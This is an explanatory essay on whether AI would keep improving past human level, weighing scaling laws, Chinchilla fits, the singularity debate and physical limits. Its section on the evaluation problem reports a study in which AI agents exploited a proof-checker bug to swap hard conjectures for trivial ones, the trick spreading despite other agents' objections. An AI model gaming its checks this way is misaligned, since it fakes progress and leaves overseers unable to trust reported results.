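# Would machine intelligence and robotics keep improving after AGI? The claim of no plateau and its scaling evidence

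## What the claim says and what it assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the cognitive abilities of a typical human across most cognitive tasks. Forecasters mostly argue about when it will arrive. Many also expect machine intelligence to keep improving far past the human level, and robots to improve too.

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, is the fullest recent treatment of the claim about machine intelligence. It starts from human-level AGI and examines how AI might develop from there. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems count as well as single ones. They expect diminishing returns, or hard limits on computation, to set the level AI eventually reaches. A footnote excludes progress in general robotics,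 so the claim about robots needs other evidence.

The "ASI" in Genewein and colleagues' title stands for artificial superintelligence, which they define as an AI system, or a collective of them, that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an example of such a group, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The AI has to beat them reliably in perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, which plays Go at a superhuman level, doesn't qualify because it does only one thing. A system could be far more capable than AGI and still fall far short of ASI.

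Most arguments about continued growth also use the term effective compute, which means physical computation multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. If a developer doubles its stock of chips and a better training method reaches the same score with a third of the computation, effective compute rises sixfold.

### The argument in four premises

Set out as an argument, the claim rests on these premises:

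1. Human level is not a ceiling on what machines can do.
2. More computation and data keep buying capability beyond human level.
3. The inputs keep growing, or research done by AI makes up for them where they do not.
4. What holds for thinking holds for robots.

Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. Whether human level is a ceiling is partly a question of principle, and one can argue it from physics or from the tasks at which machines have already overtaken people. Whether more computation will keep improving AI enough to justify its cost is disputed. Researchers have fitted scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error or performance to its size, its data or the computation used, but they disagree about how far the formulas reach and how much a given drop in error matters. The premise about inputs concerns money, chips and electricity, although AI systems that can do AI research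 might find better algorithms when nobody can afford more hardware, and each generation might help to build the next (recursive self-improvement). The premise about robots is an analogy, and readers can easily accept it without noticing.

If one of these premises is false, the effect on progress depends on which one. If human level is a ceiling, progress stops around AGI. If extra computation stops increasing capability, progress also slows or stops, though possibly at a level far above any human. If the inputs run short and AI research does not make up for the shortage, growth stalls until someone finds new money or cheaper energy. If only the analogy with robots fails, software keeps improving while robots improve more slowly.

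A person can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. Someone who gives each of the four premises, say, an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about 41% (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). But the conclusion could be true even if this argument fails. Genewein and colleagues describe three routes from AGI to superintelligence besides scaling: new kinds of algorithm, large collectives of AI systems, and recursive improvement. One route could stall without blocking the others, and they suggest that researchers might look harder for new algorithms if scaling hit its limits. So evidence that today's methods are reaching their limits would weaken the second premise without settling whether machine intelligence would stop improving.

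### Where the AGI line falls

The strength of the claim depends on how AGI is defined. Genewein and colleagues place it at the median human on most cognitive tasks, and they add that the first AGI would be superhuman at many tasks from the start, since current models already are. Under this definition, improvement after AGI begins with going from the level of an average person to that of a good professional. Many people already perform at that level, so we know it is attainable, and the claim that AI won't stop exactly at the median is fairly weak.

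*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and of forecasters with strong track records, defines AGI much more strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every primarily non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour.

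This changes the inference in two ways. First, AI research is itself a mostly non-physical occupation, so a system that meets the definition can do most of what a very good AI researcher does, at a bounded price. Part of the third premise therefore follows from the definition. Second, growth has to start near the top of the human range, where few people remain as proof that a higher level exists, so the argument depends more on the first two premises.

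Neither definition requires a body, but older ones often did. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes two examples. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky included greasing a car among the things a generally intelligent machine would do. In a later "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the machine must enter a stranger's home and make a cup of coffee. The forecasting site Metaculus still includes a physical test in its question about when the first "general AI system" will arrive, for which some 1,800 people have predicted a date. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces the criteria. A single unified system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to unmask it, and average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions. It must also pass a programming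 test and, with suitable actuators and instructions written for humans, assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari.

I don't think this definition makes the fourth premise unnecessary, because the criteria don't guarantee that any AGI would be a competent robot.

A single demonstration is enough to satisfy Metaculus's criteria, but assembling one model car on a bench is weak evidence that the same system could wire a house, or that anyone could build such robots by the million. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), also notes that these criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI.

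The forecast dates differ along with the definitions. Metaculus's median answer in March 2026 was September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the question. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2050 as the median year if they do. Different people answered the two questions, so the definitions can't explain the whole gap. If both medians proved right, the 18 years between them would count as progress after AGI by Metaculus's definition and progress towards AGI by the institute's. If progress instead stopped permanently in 2040, that would refute the claim for Metaculus's kind of AGI, but the institute's kind would never have arrived.

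### Ceiling, pause, slowdown, growth

A plateau, in the sense that matters here, is a lasting halt in the growth of some named quantity. People use the word more loosely, and it helps to keep four outcomes apart:

- **A permanent ceiling:** the quantity stops rising for good.
- **A pause of years:** it stops, and later starts again.
- **Slowing growth:** it keeps rising, by less each year.
- **Steady or accelerating growth:** it keeps rising at the same pace or faster.

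Progress in AI research has stalled before, in periods called "winters", and Sarma and colleagues consider another one plausible, whether from technical limits, a shortage of computation, tight credit, public backlash or regulation. Robot manufacturing has stalled too. According to the research group Epoch AI, factories already produced one type of robot in large numbers in the 1990s, but output then went through a long plateau until China's manufacturing expansion set off new growth in the 2010s. During that plateau, nobody could have told from the production figures alone whether growth would resume.

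Slowing growth is easy to mistake for a halt, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose that a measure of capability follows

capability = constant + 5 × log₁₀(effective compute),

so that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 5 points. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, which is roughly the current rate by Genewein and colleagues' estimate, the measure gains 5 points a year. If growth drops to a doubling each year, the measure gains 5 × log₁₀(2), or about 1.5 points. On a noisy test that could pass for a standstill over a year or two, but the measure only stops when effective compute does. Genewein and colleagues also consider a much more generous relation, in which capability rises in proportion to effective compute. Tenfold growth in the input would then mean tenfold growth in capability every year.

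Only a permanent ceiling near human level would fully contradict the claim. A pause would contradict it for as long as the pause lasted. If growth slowed, "no plateau" would still be literally true, but machines might take a century to get "far past human level" or might never get there. Genewein and colleagues say it is hard to tell which of the obstacles they discuss would halt progress for years and which would only slow it.

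### Which quantity stops

Inputs, test scores and effects on the world can each level off while the others keep moving. Sarma and colleagues report that accuracy on MMLU, the set of exam questions that Metaculus uses in its criteria, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% for several leading models by 2024, with human experts at about 90%. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, they have to flatten soon after that, even if the models keep improving. Meanwhile, the computation that developers used to train leading models had been growing four- to sixfold a year since 2010. The exam scores would therefore show a plateau even if computation kept growing, and neither measures effects on the world, such as whether offices have become more productive.

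That last step can take a long time. When American factories adopted electric power, productivity gains across the sector lagged the first adoption by two to four decades. Sarma and colleagues use this case to distinguish a capability's first appearance from its wide deployment and from measurable change in the economy. They warn that AI may not repeat the lag, since developers can distribute software almost at once. Forecasts for the different stages can be far apart. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment.

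AI's effects can also keep growing after its capability stops improving. Genewein and colleagues call one such scenario "Cognitive Industrialization". If the best models never improved again, but better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the cost of running a given task fourfold each year, a job that costs $1 billion in computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then pay for work that only the richest laboratories can afford now.

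### Implied, or only likely

Continued growth does not follow logically from AGI. The definition only requires a system to reach a certain level of capability. Growth would stop there if developers had used all the data and computation they could obtain to build the AGI, and it was no better than they were at finding improvements, but the system would still meet the definition.

An exception arises from how AGI is defined. One of the definitions that Sarma and colleagues collect requires a system that can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development and so accelerate gains in capability. This definition assumes part of the conclusion, so the open question becomes whether such a system will ever exist.

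For the other definitions, the claim has to be about probability. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a rough idea of what researchers think. AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey gave about a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing improvement, once AI can do all tasks. 80,000 Hours is sceptical of their specific numbers. An explosion is a much stronger outcome than continued growth, so anyone who gives an explosion even odds should give continued growth at least even odds.

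### Who holds which position

Genewein and colleagues cite the statistician I. J. Good (1965) and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), among others, for scenarios of an intelligence explosion. Among current forecasters, Sarma and colleagues place Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in a camp that expects scaling and AI-assisted research to produce AGI soon. Amodei expects models skilled at programming and research to build their own successors, so that progress leads to further progress. Genewein and colleagues also cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues against the singularity hypothesis, for the point that sustained growth at an ever-increasing rate is a strong assumption. They take a position in between, holding that progress is unlikely to stop near human level but that its ceiling is unknown.

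Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, holds that current language models cannot reach human-level intelligence and that a different architecture is necessary. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is even more sceptical about how far deep learning can go. Both are discussing how to reach AGI, so their doubts apply much more to whether adding computation to current methods will keep improving capability than to what a different kind of AGI might do once it existed.

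In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present a view that is mostly about AI's effects. Genewein and colleagues summarise it as the view that AI may have profound consequences, but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and at a pace societies can adapt to. Sarma and colleagues cite the paper for the bottlenecks that could keep new capabilities from changing the economy quickly, such as regulation, manufacturing and the cost of reorganising firms. One could accept that machine intelligence will keep improving after AGI and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that the world would change slowly.

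## Whether machine intelligence would stop at human level

For human level to be a ceiling, something would have to stop engineers from improving a machine at about the point where it matched a person. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that this is unlikely. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to what Genewein and colleagues mean by AGI. "AI+" is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

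1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

"Soon" means within decades. Chalmers adds the condition that nothing prevents people or machines from using their abilities, so a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest could stop progress without refuting his claim.

A ceiling at human level would block the step from AI to AI+, which Chalmers calls the extension premise. He expects people to build AI by an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Likewise, a more exact copy of a brain in a computer is still only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning does look extendible, because if an algorithm run for some length of time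 yields a machine at the human average, developers can look for a better algorithm or run the same one for longer.

A sceptic could argue that machine intelligence would stop at human level because humans are already at the upper limit of possible intelligence, because they are at a local peak from which further improvement is hard, or because their ability to design minds happens to end at exactly the human level. Chalmers can't rule these out, but he finds them implausible. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the maximum.

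### From slightly above human level to far above it

Getting from AI+ to AI++ requires a stronger assumption. A machine more intelligent than its designers should be able to design a better machine than they could, and its successor should be able to do the same. These gains continue only if each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations.

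But the gains might shrink, as Chalmers acknowledges. If each gain is half the last, starting at 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, intelligence rises by only about 21% in total, even over infinitely many generations. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) similarly argues that a system whose every improvement is half the size of the last might never more than double its intelligence, even if it kept improving itself forever.

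However, shrinking gains don't always lead to a ceiling. If the gains were instead 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, each equal to 10% divided by the generation number, intelligence would grow without limit, although it would take more than 600 generations to double. Both series show diminishing returns and start with the same two gains, so someone who had observed only two generations couldn't tell which series they were in.

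This argument treats intelligence as a single quantity, which many people doubt. Chalmers thinks the argument works without that assumption. It could be about programming ability, for example, provided that better programmers can write programs that program better than they do, and that programming ability correlates with other abilities people care about. How closely such abilities correlate in machines is an open question.

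### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues against the idea that growth in machine intelligence could keep accelerating until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In one very strong version of this idea, a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence first doubles in 7.5 months. Less than a year after that, machines are a thousand times as intelligent as at the start, and intelligence approaches infinity at 18 months.

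Thorstad starts from the view that such claims need excellent evidence, and that a period of fast growth isn't enough because fast growth often flattens out. A 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations projected in 2019 that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He also expects good ideas to become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because chipmakers kept adding labour and capital while their research productivity fell eighteenfold.

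Bottlenecks could also limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Physical limits will also constrain progress at some point, as they already do for transistors, whose diameter is only about ten times that of an atom. And intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

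Thorstad then turns to the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had argued that Alan Turing's design ability was only slightly greater than the average person's, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He also doubts that the gap was small, and notes that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design anything comparable. These objections seem right, and the Turing example gives almost no support to a thesis that has to hold over dozens of generations.

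The point about research productivity is more open to dispute. Genewein and colleagues agree that research gets harder, but argue that it would be far easier to increase the number of machine researchers than human ones. Keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. A laboratory could start 20 times as many copies of a machine researcher within hours if it took the chips from other work, or within weeks if it had to install new ones. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems, so machines will face it too. Both could be right, and growth models of self-improvement are attempts to work out whether the supply of research would grow faster than its difficulty.

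Other replies concern how much of the singularity hypothesis remains. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author argue on both philosophical and empirical grounds that it deserves to be taken more seriously than many people have recently taken it. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a middle position. It rejects the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but finds it credible that AI systems improving themselves could quickly change their capabilities enough to matter for safety.

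None of Thorstad's objections implies that machine intelligence would stop at human level. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, but disputes how fast they would improve after that. He calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and gives this as an example of growth too slow to count as an explosion. Machines improving at that rate would still eventually far surpass humans.

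### What a machine can do that a brain can't

Even a machine that reasoned no better than the median person would have advantages over that person. Genewein and colleagues list several, all of which grow with more computation. Today's language models can read multiple books in seconds. Developers can run a model on faster chips, let it work on many lines of thought in parallel, and give it a working memory far larger than a person's. They can also pause it, move it to another computer and restart it.

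Copying probably matters most. Training a human expert takes decades and produces only one expert. Once developers have trained a machine expert, they can run as many copies as their chips allow, each with everything the original has learnt. The copies can also share what they learn afterwards by replaying one another's recorded experience or, if they are similar enough, by averaging the adjustments that learning makes to their internal settings. People have to put what they know into words, which their listeners then have to turn back into knowledge.

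Whether AI systems become more intelligent by running faster or in greater numbers depends on the definition of intelligence. Chalmers stipulates that speed alone does not count, so a mediocre chemist sped up a hundredfold would be no more intelligent. He adds that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by what a whole system can achieve and how long it takes, so speed and numbers count. This helps explain why they are more confident that collectives of AI systems will pass human level than that any single system will.

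### Chess and Go

Board games are the clearest case of machines reaching human level and continuing to improve. IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, in 2016.

Machines kept improving at both chess and Go after they passed the best human players. The highest human chess rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, while the leading engines are rated above 3,500 on lists that rank engines against each other. The two scales don't match exactly, because those engines rarely play people, but nobody thinks this explains the gap. In Go, DeepMind rated the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol at 3,739 and AlphaGo Zero, which it published the following year, at 5,185. AlphaGo Zero won all hundred games the two played against each other.

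Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that the computation applied to chess and Go grew exponentially while Elo ratings rose only linearly, so each doubling of computation added roughly the same number of rating points. A lead of 400 Elo points means that the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one. The survey found the same pattern in protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. Thorstad takes this as evidence that exponential growth in computing brings at best linear growth in intelligence.

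How discouraging this is depends on the scale, because Elo points are logarithmic. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of computation adds 60 points. Four times the computation then adds 120 points, which doubles the odds against a fixed opponent. With each doubling, points rise linearly while the odds rise exponentially, growing roughly as the square root of computation. Chalmers anticipated this problem, noting that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. But the progress after 1997 or 2016 would not be a plateau on any scale.

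Chess and Go are unusually favourable to machines. The rules are exact, the goal is known, and a computer can instantly tell who has won. This allowed AlphaZero, a later DeepMind system, to teach itself. Its neural network proposes promising moves, and a search looks ahead from them to find better ones. Training then adjusts the network to propose those better moves immediately, so the next search starts from a higher level. The program can repeat this for millions of games against itself. Since the process uses no human games, there is no reason for it to slow down at human level.

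Even in chess, computation alone would not have been enough. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails there, and that engines became strong because their designers found ways to examine far fewer positions. Most human work has no referee or perfect simulator, and an improvement can take months to detect.

### Why human level might matter after all

Language models learn mostly from what people have written, which ties them to human level in a way that AlphaZero never was. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, thinks this may create an "abstraction barrier". Today's models are very good at absorbing and recombining concepts that people have already put into words, but he hypothesizes that computation alone can't discover basic new ones, because that requires an agent that has experience and can connect symbols to physical reality and back.

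Genewein and colleagues consider a hypothetical modern model trained on as much text as today, but with only science from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to build on. If they are right, the rapid rise in test scores may reflect models' mastery of existing human knowledge, and may be a poor guide to how fast they would go beyond it.

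The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence gives a different reason for concern. People take in and pass on information much more slowly than they process it internally, and he argues that this forces them to form deep models of the world and compact concepts. A machine that can read and write almost without limit may never need such concepts, and so may never learn to form them.

Even if there is a real barrier to forming new concepts, it wouldn't be at the level of a median person. Hardly anyone has ever invented a concept like force, and Genewein and colleagues themselves describe the discovery of such concepts as the work of whole societies over millennia. A machine that had mastered every existing concept in every field, and could combine them better than any specialist, would be far above AGI even if it couldn't form new ones. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model searches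 for better programs, has already found faster ways to multiply matrices, which is new knowledge built entirely from old concepts. To form new concepts, a machine would probably need to learn directly from the physical world, and the pace of experiments would then limit it.

Another difficulty is grading work that is better than one's own. Developers must recognise better answers to train a system towards them, but above human level they can no longer compare an answer with the best human one, or can't do it fast enough. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. Automatic graders help, but systems heavily optimised against a grader tend to find answers that it wrongly scores highly.

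One example is a study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), in which a group of AI agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. When the agents began to struggle, one of them discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it swap a problem for a trivial one. The trick spread quickly. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the others. In a situation like this, the number of "proven" conjectures can keep rising without any progress in mathematics.

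The evaluation problem is much worse in some fields than in others. Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. A sound proof checker can confirm a proof that no human could have found, and a chip designer can measure whether a new chip runs faster. Nobody can check a business strategy or a theory of history in that way, so in those fields machines might stay near the level of their human judges for some time. Even there, people can often recognise work they couldn't have produced. Machines might therefore far surpass people in mathematics and programming but only barely surpass them in judgement. Whether that would count as progress "far past human level" depends on how many fields the claim has to cover.

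Chalmers considers the possibility that higher intelligence exists but that people aren't clever enough to build it. The history of chess is a good reply, because Deep Blue beat Kasparov even though its engineers could never have done so themselves. To build a machine that outperforms them, designers need a process that improves it and a way to tell that it has improved, which leads back to the evaluation problem. Human researchers could still limit the pace, because they are few and take years to train.

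### What many copies add

If single systems did stall near human level, progress would depend on what large numbers of them could do together. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, and say it is hard to argue that this would fall short of superintelligence. They are unsure which tasks it would work for. Human groups outdo individuals partly because their members can work in parallel and partly because they specialise. Copies of a single model can work in parallel, but how much they gain from one another beyond that is an open question.

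Ramez Naam, a futurist who has become sceptical of the larger claims about self-improving AI, examined the experiments on adding more agents in October 2026. He found that extra agents get through many problems faster but help much less with solving harder problems, where the gains often shrink very quickly and may even stop.

His comparison of different kinds of diminishing returns shows that if output grows as the number of agents raised to some power, the exponent makes an enormous difference. The last column below applies his exponents to an increase from 100 agents to a billion.

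| Exponent | Agents needed to double output | Growth in output from 100 agents to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (in proportion) | 2 times as many | 10 million times |
| 0.5 | 4 times as many | about 3,200 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times as many | about 25 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times as many | about 5 times |

Logarithmic returns are weaker still. If every tenfold increase in agents added 5 points to a test score, going from 100 agents to a billion would add 35 points. Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse. By contrast, Eth and Davidson's illustrative model of self-improvement assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Chan and colleagues (2026) go further and assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

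The best-known result on the other side comes from OpenAI, which announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, after running around 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours. Naam responds that the number of agents doesn't show what the last 9,000 contributed. That is a fair point, but nobody has shown that a hundred agents would have been enough.

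Naam admits that the experiments are imperfect and fewer than he would like. They also used today's models, and later ones may be better at dividing up work. For now, his evidence is a good reason to doubt that a billion copies of a mediocre researcher would make the discoveries of a great one. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they would outperform any human organisation, because much of what organisations do consists of many separate tasks, where speed matters most. Noah Smith, who republished the analysis on his blog, isn't sure how much the question matters while the underlying models keep improving so steadily, but it would matter a great deal if that improvement stopped.

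### Limits that bind any system

A formal theory describes the most intelligent agent possible. The Legg–Hutter score measures intelligence as average performance across all tasks that a computer could pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. An idealised agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible score. No real computer can run AIXI, but some algorithms approximate it, and in principle they keep getting closer with more computation. Human level has no special status on this scale. Genewein and colleagues warn, however, that even linear improvement in the brute-force approximations requires very rapid growth in computation, so the theory shows that scores above human level are possible but not that reaching them is practical.

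Physics also sets limits. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. A data centre that draws a gigawatt has enough power for up to 50 million times as many. Landauer's principle therefore limits what a given supply of energy can do, but a machine can have a far larger supply than a brain.

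The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a system can communicate. The fastest nerve signals travel at around 100 metres a second, so they need about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a 15-centimetre brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine the size of a small country could, in principle, pass a signal end to end as quickly as a brain does. Other physical laws limit how fast matter can compute and how much information can fit into a given space with a given amount of energy. Chalmers accepts that such limits exist, but sees little reason to think human thought is anywhere near them.

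Some problems are out of reach for mathematical reasons. No program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Playing provably perfect chess would require an exhaustive search far too large even for very advanced computers. But chess engines beat every human without playing perfectly, and for many other hard problems, a good approximation takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for an exact answer. To show that machines couldn't do much better than people at some task, one would need to prove that no good approximation exists, and Genewein and colleagues note that theorists understand the limits on approximations much less well than the limits on exact solutions. Often the only way to find out how good an approximation can be is to search for better ones.

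Chaos comes closest to limiting machines to roughly what people can already do. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, for example, measuring everything a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about twenty days, and greater intelligence can't replace missing measurements. On tasks like these, a superintelligence with today's instruments might do only slightly better than today's forecasters. Proving theorems, writing software and designing chips don't depend on predicting a chaotic system weeks ahead, so chaos gives no reason to expect a ceiling on those tasks.

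## Scaling laws and the price of each further gain

Most of the evidence that capability keeps improving with more computation and data comes from language models. Developers first train such a model to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. Loss is the model's average prediction error, calculated as the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of about 2.3, and one that always gave it 20% would have a loss of about 1.6.

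In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss, a measure of a model's error, falls as a power law when developers add computation, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each doubling of an input cuts the loss by a small, fixed fraction. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the finding was influential because the power laws held over many orders of magnitude. A laboratory could therefore train small, cheap models to predict how a very expensive one would perform.

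Training a language model takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens it learns from. For a fixed number of operations, a larger model has to learn from fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces this advice to their flawed practice of extrapolating from the early part of many training runs, which favours large models that train only briefly.

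*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues, corrected the earlier advice. After training over 400 models, they concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with the same computation as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but on four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks, and because the computation was the same, the gain came from dividing it differently between model size and data.

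### What it costs to halve the error

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in a formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*L* is the loss, and *N* and *D* are again parameters and tokens. *E* is the irreducible loss, which no amount of scale removes. The term *A*/*N*ᵃ is the extra loss from too small a model, and *B*/*D*ᵇ is the extra loss from too little text. Their sum is the reducible loss. The constants *A* and *B* set how large these terms are to begin with, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

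To halve the reducible loss, a developer who always divides the budget optimally has to halve both terms, because they stay in the same proportion as the budget grows. Halving the first takes a model 2^(1/a) times as large, and halving the second takes 2^(1/b) times as much text. Computation is proportional to *N* × *D*, so it has to rise by the product of these two factors.

| Fit | *a* | *b* | Larger model | More text | More computation |
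|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 7.7 times | 11.9 times | 91 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 7.7 times | 11.4 times | 88 times |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.3 times | 6.7 times | 49 times |

Each halving of the reducible loss multiplies the required computation by the same factor, so cutting that loss to a quarter takes about 2,400 times the computation under the refit, and about 7,700 times under the original fit before rounding.

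In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the original data points, which they reconstructed from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The original formula fitted these points badly because the program that searched for the best values had stopped too early, and rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the errors worse. Hoffmann and colleagues had also reported margins of error so narrow that justifying them would have required over 600,000 training runs.

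The advice on dividing the budget has held up better than the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it after perturbing the original analysis in several ways. The compute needed for a halving is less certain. If both exponents in the refit are off by one standard error in the same direction, the estimate moves from 49 to roughly 40 or 60. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that the fitting method is still widely used and that its grid of starting values is chosen by rules of thumb.

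The formula also implies a plateau, because the loss can never fall below *E*. Under the refit, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible. A loss of 1.97 means the model gave the right token an average probability of 13.9% (as a geometric mean). About fifty times the computation would raise that to 15.0%, and infinite computation to 16.2%. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can predict with certainty how a sentence that starts "She ordered a" will continue.

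Nobody knows exactly where this floor is, either. Hoffmann and colleagues put *E* at 1.69. The two estimates differ by 0.12, almost as much as the roughly 0.16 of reducible loss that Chinchilla had left on the refit.

If the scaling laws are right, loss will level off. Capability will then keep growing only if very small improvements in prediction can produce large improvements in what a model can do.

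### From loss to capability

There are good reasons to think they can. Small gains in prediction multiply over a long text. Raising the probability per token from 13.9% to 15.0% makes the actual text of a 100-token passage about 2,500 times as probable under the model. An average can also obscure improvement on the tokens that matter most. In a worked solution to a physics problem, most of the words are easy to guess and only a few depend on getting the physics right. A model that learns the physics improves mainly on those few tokens, so its average loss hardly changes.

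*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between loss and ability in chess. Small language models were trained to predict the moves in human games, then trained by reinforcement learning to solve chess puzzles. Models with a lower loss on the human games went on to solve more puzzles. With enough reinforcement learning, ranking the models by loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by puzzle score (an absolute rank correlation of 0.99). A model with a billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that loss tracks ability within one field, but weaker evidence on whether a lower loss on ordinary text brings abilities that hardly appear in that text.

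Capability may also increase in jumps. Researchers have described "emergent" abilities that small models lack and larger ones suddenly have, which would make a smooth loss curve a poor guide to what larger models will be able to do. Genewein and colleagues cite later analyses suggesting that at least some of these jumps are artefacts of how people measure performance.

Simple arithmetic shows how that can happen. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the model fails unless it gets every step right. It completes the task 0.5% of the time at 90% accuracy per step, 8% at 95%, and 61% at 99%. A researcher who looked only at completed tasks would see an ability seem to appear suddenly, while one who looked at single steps would see steady improvement. Both would be right, and the jump is real for someone who needs the whole task done.

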